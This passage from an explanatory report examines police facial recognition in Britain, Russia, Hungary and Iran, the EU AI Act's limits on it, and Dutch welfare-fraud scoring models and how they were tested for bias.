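The arrest figures give some idea of who is on the lists. Of the people arrested in the year to September 2025, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the Met, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. These grounds are much narrower than the list of suspicious traits in the Xinjiang police app, and an outsider can check most of them against a warrant or a case file.

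The rules for searching stored photographs are looser than those for live cameras, which matters because the database includes people whom police arrested and then released without charge. Choudhury was in it because of a mistake. ICO audits found that five forces complied better with data protection law when using live cameras than when searching stored photographs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

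### Thompson and Carlo in the High Court

On 23 February 2024, a live facial recognition camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him, asked for identification and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. They argued that it gave officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras, which breached the rights to private life, expression and assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights.

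Any interference with these rights must be based on rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. In an earlier case, *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police lacked clear criteria for whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. On 21 April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Met's policy was clear enough, because the three permitted situations, the watchlist criteria and senior authorisation together limited what officers could do.

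The claimants objected that police could designate crime hotspots partly on "operational experience", and that the policy let them film crowds across large parts of London. The judges answered that the phrase meant the force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data, not an officer's hunch. They added that the number of people passing a place was not a criterion for choosing it. They refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered, saying these addressed its reach and effectiveness rather than its lawfulness.

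Thompson and Carlo did not argue that live face recognition is unlawful in principle or that the policy is disproportionate. They brought no claim under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. On the evidence before it, the court was not persuaded that concerns about discrimination affected the policy's lawfulness. It did not decide whether the software treats black and white people equally. The ruling concerned only the 2024 policy, which the Met adopted more than six months after officers stopped Thompson.

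Both claimants planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Big Brother Watch was still raising money for the appeal on 30 April, according to its *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026).

### The planned law and watchdog

The EU's AI law restricts live face recognition by police, but Britain has no statute specifically for the technology. On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would introduce one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies that use face recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would take over the work of existing regulators in this area, check compliance and enforce standards.

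William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who now oversees police use of both technologies, welcomed the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable, how national technical standards would emerge, and whether the new body would have enough money. The answers would determine whether a watchdog could stop police chiefs from lowering a threshold, as they did in 2024, or require them to publish error rates by group for the pictures they actually search.

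The rules are due to be part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament at the time of Webster's statement on 17 November. Three days later, Big Brother Watch (2026) responded to the Met's announcement that 100 officers were testing handheld face recognition, which lets them photograph people in the street and search for a match on the spot. The group found that black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of such scans in South Wales but only 7% of the population. Population figures don't show whom officers had grounds to stop, but a gap that large can arise before the software compares any faces.

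## Cameras used against protesters and women in Moscow, Budapest and Tehran

Cameras can lead police to the person they want even when that person has done nothing harmful. Russian police used them to find a man who had protested alone. Hungary's parliament allowed face recognition against people who joined a banned Pride march, and Iran's authorities use cameras, drones and informers against women who go out without a headscarf. These uses are deliberate, whereas British police who arrest someone on a wrong face match have failed by their own standards.

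More accurate software can lead to more people being punished for peaceful protest. Suppose police have clear pictures of 1,000 people at a peaceful but banned march, and fine everyone the software names. If the software identifies 60% of the marchers, 600 of them are fined. If it identifies 99%, 990 are fined. The more accurate software may also make fewer false matches, which spares people who were never there, but it results in fines for 390 more marchers.

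### A lone protester in the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom the authorities were prosecuting over peaceful protests. During routine internet monitoring, police found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. They arrested him on a metro train a week later.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) reconstructs how Moscow police found the protester Nikolay Glukhin. Some of the steps are documented, but the court inferred the two that involve face recognition.

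| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Police took screenshots from the Telegram channel | Police records |
| They collected camera footage from stations he had passed through | Police records |
| Software matched the pictures to his name | Glukhin's account, which the court accepted |
| Live cameras located him on the day of his arrest | Glukhin's account of what officers told him, which the court accepted |

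The court took into account that Russian law did not require police to record their use of face recognition, so Glukhin had no record to request. It also noted that police had identified him very quickly from a few screenshots, and that the government neither explicitly denied using the technology nor explained how else police had identified him. According to *European Court of Human Rights*, a statement by the free speech group ARTICLE 19, officers told Glukhin that his name was on a list of wanted persons.

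Russian law generally lets a person demonstrate alone without telling the authorities, unless they use an object that can be quickly assembled and taken apart. A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object and fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280.

### The court's reasoning on privacy and expression

The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Glukhin on 4 July 2023. According to Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez's *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, it was the first judgment on whether face recognition is compatible with human rights.

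A state may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. The judges doubted that Russia met the first condition. Its rules allowed the processing of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", without specifying in which situations, against whom, or under whose supervision. The judges accepted that the police had a legitimate aim, preventing crime.

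The court decided the case on whether using face recognition was necessary. It reasoned that a more intrusive technology needs a stronger justification, and that live face recognition needs the strongest. Glukhin's offence was administrative, not criminal, under Russian law, and he had not blocked traffic, damaged property or hurt anyone. Using the technology on a peaceful demonstrator could also discourage others from protesting. The court therefore found that using it this way met no "pressing social need".

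The conviction also breached his freedom of expression. The Russian courts had punished him for failing to give notice of his protest, without asking whether it had endangered anyone. The European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay him €9,800 in damages, plus costs.

Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, points out that the judgment does not rule out police face recognition, provided there are detailed rules and safeguards against arbitrary use. That is right about the court's doubts over Russian law, but detailed rules alone would not have justified the search for Glukhin, because the court also found it unnecessary. A government with detailed rules for using face recognition to find peaceful protesters would still have to explain why it needs to find them.

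### Stops before a protest

By September 2017, Moscow had equipped more than 3,000 street cameras with live face recognition. It added the technology to the metro the following spring. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases for an investigation published in March 2023 and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police had detained most of them in 2021, after they joined demonstrations.

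After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, police also began stopping known activists in the metro before they could reach a protest. Reuters based this finding on interviews with more than two dozen detainees and on information from OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests. Detentions clustered on days when the authorities expected protests, such as the Russia Day holiday in June 2022.

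The court records are strong evidence for the arrests of 2021. The evidence for the later stops comes mostly from detainees' accounts, including what officers told them. Nobody outside the police has published the watchlist, so the criteria have to be inferred from who was stopped, and having protested before seems to have been enough. Glukhin had broken a trivial rule, but some of the people stopped later were only riding a train. Even perfect facial recognition could not have shown whether they were going to a demonstration or to work.

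Russians can no longer challenge such stops at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Russia was subject to the court's decisions until 16 September 2022, according to Biometric Update's *ECJ hits Russia with human rights violations due to facial recognition use*. The court could decide Glukhin's case in 2023 because the events took place before that date. But under a law passed in June 2022, Russia does not carry out judgments that became final after 15 March of that year, and the judgment in his case became final in October 2023.

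In April 2023 a Moscow recruitment official said the city would also use video surveillance to help find men liable for military service.

### Hungary's ban on Pride

Hungary is still a member of the Council of Europe, to which the Strasbourg court belongs, and of the EU. In February 2025 its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said the annual Budapest Pride march should not take place. His party's MPs introduced a bill in March and passed it within a day. It took effect on 15 April.

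The law applied the restrictions in a 2021 child protection act, which limited what minors could see, to public assemblies. It banned any assembly that broke section 6/A of the act or displayed a substantial element of the content prohibited there, according to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026). That content included anything that promoted homosexuality or gender reassignment. Police had to ban such events.

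In Hungary, attending a banned march became a petty offence with a fine of up to €500, around 40% of the median salary according to RECLAIM's *Hungary's Pride Ban*. Organisers faced up to a year in prison.

Parliament also widened the use of face recognition. Police can send a picture of an unknown person to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, a separate body that runs the search. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, pointed out that the change lets police do this for any petty offence, which includes jaywalking as well as attending Pride.

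Hungary's government said it wanted to protect children by banning assemblies that broke the child protection rules, according to *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*, a summary by the law firm CMS. A constitutional amendment passed that spring put children's rights above every other fundamental right except the right to life. But a marcher committed the offence whether or not a child was watching, and the wider search power had no connection to children.

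A list of people fined for attending Pride would also have given the state unreliable clues about their sexual orientation. Many marchers come to support others, but an official reading the list might not make that distinction.

### What happened at the march

Police banned the 2025 Budapest Pride march, but it went ahead on 28 June with the support of the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony. Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*, gives an estimate of a quarter of a million people, while the organisers estimated 350,000 to 400,000. Either figure would make it the largest Pride the city has seen.

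Police did not intervene. No published account of the march reports a fine based on a face match, and there is no public evidence that the institute searched for anyone in the crowd. So the law's use against marchers remained only a threat. It may have kept some people at home, but the turnout suggests it drew many more to the march.

The size of the crowd also made the threat hard to carry out. If a police officer needs half an hour to handle each fine, 250,000 fines would take 125,000 hours, or more than 70 years of one person's full-time work. Software can identify people quickly, but each case still needs paperwork and may lead to an appeal. The police could instead have fined a few hundred people as an example, but they would have had to choose whom.

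Prosecutors did charge Karácsony, as well as Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised a banned Pride in Pécs that autumn, but both were easy to find without a camera.

### The law after the 2026 election

Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who took office in May. On 21 April the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, found that the child protection act's ban on content showing homosexuality breached EU law. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against both organisers, according to Népszava's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026).

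Police allowed the Pride march of 27 June 2026 without giving reasons, although the clause they had used to ban the 2025 march was still in force. Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told Népszava that they could have relied on the EU ruling. Because they did not, he suspected that they had banned the 2025 march on the then prime minister's instructions and allowed the next because the government had changed. Magyar told RTL (*A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány*, 2026) that police could have allowed the 2025 march under the existing rules. If he was right, police discretion determined whether 250,000 people counted as offenders.

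On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament rewrote the child protection act by 139 votes to 51 (Bayer, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, 2026). The act now aims to protect minors from content that could seriously harm their development, and no longer singles out sexual or gender diversity (Meduza, *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions from 2021 child protection*, 2026). Judging by the wording, the assembly ban has probably lost most of its force against Pride if it still refers to section 6/A. Advocates are still asking for a review of other provisions.

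Hungarian police may still have the power to use face recognition to search for jaywalkers. That power does not depend on any law about homosexuality, so rewriting the child protection act would not remove it. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that in June six rights groups asked the government to restore the older, narrower rules and then consult the public on how serious an offence should be before police may search for a face. Reports of the October vote mention no such change.

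### The EU's ban on live face recognition

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI across the union according to risk, has banned some uses since 2 February 2025. One of them is "real-time remote biometric identification" by police in publicly accessible places, which includes live face recognition. Police may use it only if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- looking for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
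- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, such as murder or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing it. Police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and get approval beforehand from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. They may look only for specific people, and they may not act against anyone solely because of a match.

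The Act sets weaker rules for searches made afterwards, which it treats as "high-risk" instead of banning. Police searching recorded footage for a particular suspect need approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They don't need approval to first identify a possible suspect if the search rests on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal case, a threat of crime or a missing person.

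The two kinds of search differ in timing. A search counts as live if the capture, comparison and identification all happen "without a significant delay". The definition includes short delays so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but the Act does not define a significant delay in minutes or hours.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. A police force that uses the same system against ordinary crime must follow the Act for that use.

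### Whether the Hungarian law broke the ban

A live search for marchers would have been illegal under the EU's AI Act. Taking part in a banned assembly is not on the Act's list of crimes, and the penalties, a fine for participants and at most a year in prison for organisers, were below its four-year minimum. The exceptions for terrorist threats and searches for missing people did not cover a peaceful march either. In *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act* (Zsiros, 2025), the MEP Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, said the plan broke the rules.

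It is less certain that the Hungarian system was live, because a search that begins when an officer sends a photograph to another institution looks more like one made after the event. The digital rights network EDRi disagrees. In *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*, it calls the technology "near real-time" and argues that using it to identify and fine participants falls under the ban.

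Either reading can be correct, depending on what police do. The search is hard to distinguish from a live one if officers photograph someone and get a name while the march is still passing, but it is not live if they send in the footage the following week. The Hungarian law did not specify which they would do, and police never showed how they would have done it.

In June 2025, the EU's AI Act gave the Budapest marchers little protection against searches made the week after the march. Its rules for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026. Even under those rules, identifying an unknown marcher from a photograph might have counted as a first identification, which needs no approval. A lawyer could still argue that a petty offence isn't a "criminal offence" and so cannot justify a search. EU data protection law already allowed police to process biometric data only where strictly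 necessary. The strongest objection, as at the Strasbourg court, was that identifying peaceful marchers was not necessary.

In heise online's *Pride parades*, Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act for Benifei, rejected the idea that Hungary could have called Pride a matter of national security. Her view fits a system that ordinary police use to issue fines, but it would be harder to apply to an intelligence service that ran its own cameras and kept people's names without fining anyone.

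In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. For uses such as police face searches, the rules would take effect by December 2027 at the latest. EU lawmakers took up the plan in 2026. The ban on live facial recognition would stay in force, but people whom police identify from recordings would wait longer for the Act's protection.

Rights groups asked the European Commission in October 2025 to open a case against Hungary, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. The EU ruling that led prosecutors to drop the charges in 2026 concerned the child protection act, so it did not settle how the AI Act applies to facial recognition searches at a protest.

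### Hijab enforcement in Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 the morality police arrested Jina Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old, over her hijab. She died in custody, and protests spread across the country. That November the UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission to investigate the crackdown on the protests.

The mission's report of March 2025 describes the growing use of technology to enforce the dress rules. An app called Nazer lets police and vetted members of the public report a woman in a vehicle by entering its number plate, the place and the time. The system then flags the car to police and texts its registered owner a warning that police will impound the car if the owner ignores the message. By September 2024 users could also report women in taxis and ambulances and on public transport.

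According to the mission, the authorities have also flown drones over Tehran and parts of southern Iran to check whether women were wearing hijab, and installed face recognition at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran. Iran's government defends compulsory hijab on grounds of law, religion and public morality. The mission considers enforcing the rule to be discrimination against women and girls.

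Before the app's expansion, between mid-April and mid-June 2023, police sent almost a million warnings to women in cars, according to figures from a police spokesman published by Amnesty International. They also sent 133,174 messages ordering owners to stop using a car for a set period, confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 "repeat offenders" to the courts. Police may have sent several messages about the same car, so these are not counts of women. They sent about 500 warnings for each car they confiscated, which suggests that the system works mainly by frightening people.

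None of this requires artificial intelligence. With Nazer, a human observer decides that a woman is breaking the rule, and software links the plate to the car's owner. That link can point to the wrong person, as when agents in Maine traced a car to a woman who had not been there. In Iran the owner may be a father, a husband or a taxi driver, and may not have been in the car. The threat of having the car impounded gives owners a reason to police the woman's clothes themselves.

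Evidence that cameras identify women by their faces in the street is weaker. In September 2022 an Iranian official said the government planned to use face recognition for this, and a hijab bill that parliament passed a year later told police to develop AI systems that work with fixed and mobile cameras. Some women have received warnings although no officer stopped them. Face recognition could explain this, but so could a number plate, a phone or an informer. The face recognition at Amirkabir University covers only one gate.

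Iran suspended its new hijab law in December 2024, shortly before it was due to take effect, amid fears of renewed unrest. The law would have allowed long prison sentences and fines equivalent to up to $12,000. The older dress rules stayed in place, and three months later the mission still described Nazer as in use.

More recent evidence from Anthropic's report on the Iranian units that used Claude concerns political opponents and does not connect the units to hijab cases. If the police combined cameras with phone-matching tools like the units' own, they could warn the woman herself instead of the car's owner.

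## Dutch welfare fraud scores and the testing of a model for bias

Every welfare state has to check whether people are entitled to their benefits, so Dutch agencies that scored claimants for fraud had a more ordinary aim than police who look for women without headscarves. Between 2013 and 2023, the tax authority and the cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam each used a model to choose whom to investigate. Outsiders have examined these models unusually closely. Researchers saw the menus of a police app in Xinjiang, and a court in Oregon heard how officers used one, but journalists obtained Rotterdam's trained model and ran it on data about real claimants.

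### How the tax authority scored childcare claims

The Dutch state covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to 96% for some of the poorest. The tax authority's benefits office pays the money in advance and settles the exact amount later, so parents may have to return some of it. Paying before checking makes the scheme easy to cheat. In the "Bulgarian fraud", which became a scandal in 2013, a gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

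Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the authority introduced that year. Developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect, and used several dozen risk factors. Each factor an application met added points to its risk score. The model also learned from further cases. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It suspended payments on the highest-scoring ones and sent those applications to an official, who was not told why they had scored high.

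One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and applicants who weren't got higher scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty answered that it did, even though the model treated all foreign nationalities the same. Amnesty is right, since two otherwise identical applications would get different scores if only one came from a Dutch citizen.

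In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found three breaches of privacy law. The benefits office had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which it did not need. It had also used nationality in the model when a less intrusive check would have been enough, and to search for organised fraud. The regulator judged both uses of nationality discriminatory as well as unlawful. Some check on foreign claimants is legitimate, because they qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, but lawful residence does not show whether someone filled in the form correctly.

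Officials used a cruder method than the model to look for organised fraud. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. The alert covered at most 2.5% of the people they investigated.

In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on second nationalities and did not select people for checks by nationality. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete. More than 1.4 million people still had a second nationality on file in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), though the office should have deleted those entries in 2014.

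### From a high score to a debt

An official who reviewed a flagged application could label the parent a fraudster over any error, however small. The office could reclaim everything it had paid because of a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share. If a parent with that label owed more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. The poorest families owed the most because they had received the most. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer.

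The tax authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. Like the arrest quotas in Xinjiang and Oregon, this requirement rewarded officials for results whether or not they had the right person.

Families fell into debt, lost their homes and broke up. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called their treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The state promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, and by mid-2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward.

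Nobody has published the model's false positive rate or how many of these parents it selected. Officials also selected families by hand. Even a flawless model would have ruined people, because the rules turned a real but trivial mistake into a debt of tens of thousands of euros.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights obtained data on everyone who received the allowance in 2014 and 2018 and compared the odds of selection for people of foreign and Dutch descent. Its account, on the site of Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, gives the gaps as odds ratios, where 1 means that both groups had the same odds.

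| How the office singled people out | Odds ratio 2014 | Odds ratio 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| "High allowance, high risk" rule | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Organised fraud team | 16.10 | programme ended |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

If half of all claimants were of foreign descent, about 89 of every 100 people the model selected at the 2014 ratio would be of foreign descent. The ratios measure how often people were selected, not how often the model was wrong. They also do not adjust for income, so larger claims by poorer families may explain part of the gap. The Institute considered the ratios enough to presume discrimination, so the tax authority has to disprove it in each individual complaint. About half of the parents the state had recognised as victims were born abroad.

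The regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its use of nationality, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The junior finance minister told parliament in December 2021 that she had already endorsed the regulator's findings. In April 2022, the regulator fined the tax administration another €3.7 million for its fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The list had no legal basis and many of its entries were incorrect, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*.

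### The court ruling against SyRI

By then a court had already stopped another national system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), which linked data from several parts of government to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. On 5 February 2020 the court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to private life on which Nikolay Glukhin also relied (The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020)).

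The court objected that outsiders could not see or check how SyRI worked. According to Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, the court also saw a substantial risk of discrimination by income and ethnicity, because the authorities used the system in so-called problem neighbourhoods. A search limited to poor districts will find fraud only there, much as police record crime where they patrol. The American Society of International Law reported that Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned the judges that the system threatened the rights of the poorest in particular, and that the court ordered the government to stop using it.

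In the United States, courts rarely review how an agency picks people to investigate. The Hague court reviewed the legislation behind SyRI, a national system, so its ruling did not depend on proof that SyRI had wrongly flagged any particular person. But the ruling concerned only that system, and Rotterdam kept scoring its own residents until late 2021.

### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began ranking them with a model that the consulting firm Accenture had helped build, and it investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some had to send in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes to see who lived there.

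*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, working with WIRED, obtained the system. The journalists asked dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam handed over its model and code. The city refused to release the training data, but sent charts of it in a web file. The journalists found the underlying records, without names or postcodes, in the file's code.

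The model uses 315 inputs, including age, gender, language, district and the length of a person's last relationship. It consists of 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine questions that ends in a number. The software builds the trees one at a time, and each corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. To score a person, it adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

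Suppose a model had only two decision trees. The first adds 0.3 for a person who has not passed a Dutch test and subtracts 0.1 for one who has. The second adds 0.2 for a woman with children and nothing for a woman without. For a man, it adds 0.1 if he shares a home and subtracts 0.1 if he doesn't. A mother who passed the test totals −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. A father who passed it and lives alone totals −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2. A standard formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)), turns these totals into scores of 0.52 and 0.45. Having children raises a woman's score but doesn't affect a man's, so the effect of a trait depends on the person's other traits.

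The training data, drawn from 12,707 earlier investigations, had serious flaws. Half of the people investigated had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880, yet youth raised the score more than any other trait. Half of the people had the code "0" for native language, and the city could not say what it meant.

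*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that 54 of the inputs to the fraud score were caseworkers' impressions. One was a comment field, and the software registered only whether it was filled in. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note praising their ambition. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes were used to calculate a fraud score.

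The labels were also flawed because they put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud into one category, even though the city says many breaches happen because recipients must report small changes immediately, through a process many of them do not understand.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. If this means that people the model selected were one and a half times as likely to have broken a rule as people selected at random, about 32% of those it selected had broken one.

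| 1,000 investigations | Chosen by the model | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| People who had broken a rule | about 315 | about 210 |
| People who had not | about 685 | about 790 |

The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who looked at the city's performance curve, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is slightly harsh on these figures, since the model found about 105 more breaches per 1,000 investigations than random selection would have. But about 6,300 of the 30,000 recipients would have been in breach, and the model's top 1,000 would have included only 5% of them.

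### Changing one trait at a time

Braun and colleagues tested the model in two ways. First they compared the scores of groups in the unaltered training data, for instance men and women. A gap between men and women in this test could have another cause, such as women being younger on average. So they also made copies of the whole data set that differed in only one trait. In one copy everybody was a man and in the other everybody was a woman, so any difference in the scores came from gender alone. They counted a score as high if it fell in the top tenth.

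| Trait | Groups as they were | Only this trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | almost 2 times as likely to score high | over 1.5 times |
| Poor Dutch on all the language inputs | – | 2.2 times |
| Has children | just over 2 times | 1.09 times the average rate, with one child |
| Is a woman | slightly more likely | 1.25 times |
| Struggles financially | over 2 times | – |

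Most of the gap between parents and other people disappears in the second test, so it came mainly from other traits that go with parenthood. The gap in average scores between women and men nearly doubles, from 0.01 to almost 0.02. Women in the data had other traits that lowered their scores, and these partly hid the penalty for being a woman. A city that looked only at average scores by gender would have underestimated that penalty.

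The Pulitzer Center's article begins with an imaginary claimant, a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. He ranks 16,815 out of 30,000, and anyone ranked above 27,000 risks investigation. The journalists changed his data step by step until he became "Sara", a single mother.

| Change | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Typical man | 16,815 |
| Now a woman | 21,357 |
| With two children | 23,491 |
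| Single after a long relationship | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 28,717 |

Sara differs from the man in eight of the 315 inputs, none of which is evidence that she has concealed anything. A similar series of changes turned him into "Yusef", an Arabic speaker with little Dutch who shares a flat in a migrant neighbourhood and whose caseworker doubts he will find work, and moved him to 28,746th place. The effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made, because the model's decision trees combine traits. The ranks are estimates, because the journalists simulated them from the average and spread of real scores.

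The tests show that the model treated people differently, but not that it was wrong about them. If single mothers failed to report changes more often, a well-made model would also give them higher scores. Braun and colleagues asked for the outcomes of past investigations by group, and the city refused. Those outcomes would give an uncertain answer anyway, because the investigations began in different ways. If officials investigated most women because of neighbours' tips and most men at random, women would look more dishonest in the data even if they were not. Rotterdam also checked some people at random each year, and it could have used those results to compare the groups fairly.

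Rotterdam's code included a script to test for over-represented groups, but the city never ran it. The city did run similar checks, found over-representation and removed some inputs, but kept using the model. In 2021 the councillor Richard Moti still insisted that the model had no bias. The city stopped using it later that year, after government-backed auditors found that residents could not learn whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results. Rotterdam accepted the journalists' overall findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

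### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam started designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, with these failures in mind. The city had itself used a cruder tool, the "fraudescorekaart". Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes it as a spreadsheet that over a hundred Dutch municipalities used for two decades. The spreadsheet's risk factors included education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender.

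Smart Check scored new welfare applications, not people already receiving welfare. Normally, a caseworker reviewed each application and sent suspicious ones to the investigations department. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. Amsterdam wanted software to do the first screening so that there would be fewer investigations and more of them would be justified, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by MIT Technology Review and its partners.

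The designers limited the model to 15 inputs, including a person's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution for each input, so that staff could see what had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

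The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some inputs, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was disproportionate. By that estimate, 1,600 applications would include about 48 fraudulent ones. The model looked for any application worth investigating, a much larger category than fraud, but the low rate of fraud still makes the council's objection a serious one.

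Amsterdam also had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which the city calculated at the journalists' request.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
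| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60% | 67% |

Flags on non-Dutch applicants were correct more often than flags on Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were also much more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. Both can be true because the groups had different base rates, with the figures implying that staff had judged 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating.

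The city decided to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged for investigation. It argued that precision measured efficiency and ignored the harm to people. Even if both groups had 13.7 wrongly flagged people per 100, the false positive rate would remain 26% for Dutch applicants and be about 34% for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants counted as blameless.

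### Correcting the model and trying it on real applicants

The first version of the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city corrected only the nationality gap, by reweighting the training data.

Suppose the old files cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff judged 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants worth investigating. If nationality made no difference, there would be 50 in each group. A common method weights each file by the expected number divided by the actual number. Suspicious Western files then count 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 times and suspicious non-Western files 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 times. These weights are reversed for the unsuspicious files. Suspicion is now equally common in both weighted groups, so the model gains little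 from using inputs that stand in for nationality.

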